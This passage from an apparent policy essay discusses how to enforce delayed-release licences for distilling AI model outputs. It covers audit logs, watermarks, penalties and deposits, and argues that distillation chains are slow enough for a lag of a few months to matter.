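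Auditors could compare the seller's delivery log with a list of everything the licensee used in training. To allow this, the licensee would record a digital fingerprint of each training file before the run began. The licensee could still leave files off the list, but hidden patterns in the teacher's text might expose some omissions. Fedasiuk (2026) recounts in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. If he is right, some traces survive training, though a company might remove them by rewriting the text first.

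Penalties have to make up for the violations auditors miss. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest fines scaled to a model's impact, public notices of violations, and temporary suspension of future releases. A licensee could also pay a deposit before receiving any outputs and forfeit it for publishing early. The deposit could be collected even from a startup that had run out of money by the time anyone discovered the breach.

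### Do chains of distillation make any rule futile?

A sceptic could object that these rules would constrain only developers who follow them, since Claude's capabilities have allegedly passed through Chinese open-weight models back to American companies. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a series of launches in which prominent American developers built products on Chinese open models. If capabilities spread this way anyway, making licensees wait seems pointless. Fedasiuk adds that nobody can enforce a ban on distillation itself, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

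Much of this is true, but the constraint already accounts for it. T measures how long open-weight models take to match a closed one by any means, including unauthorised copying and chains of several student models. If chains worked quickly, T would be short, and under the conditions a licence would either be worthless or have to start almost at once.

T has been about seven months, even though copying can begin within a day of a model's release. These chains are slow because each student has to finish training before it can teach another, each step loses some ability, and companies still need chips and good methods of their own. Fedasiuk attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that stopping the covert extraction would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

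A lag is meant to provide a delay of only a few months. A browser maker that has three more months to deliver a fix protects its users even if every attacker has the skill by the end of the year. A short delay also protects a developer's income, since a developer earns most from a model in its early months.

The objection is stronger as a complaint about fairness, because any lag gives a head start to foreign competitors that ignore the rule. Enforcement can reduce that head start by targeting fake accounts and evasion of access controls. Sokhansanj considers this a sounder basis for policy than treating a model's outputs as property. He also suggests that CAISI measure how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities and whether existing open-weight models already contribute as much. If CAISI found that distillation contributed little, stricter enforcement would barely raise T,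 and the wide range in the table's last case could not be achieved.
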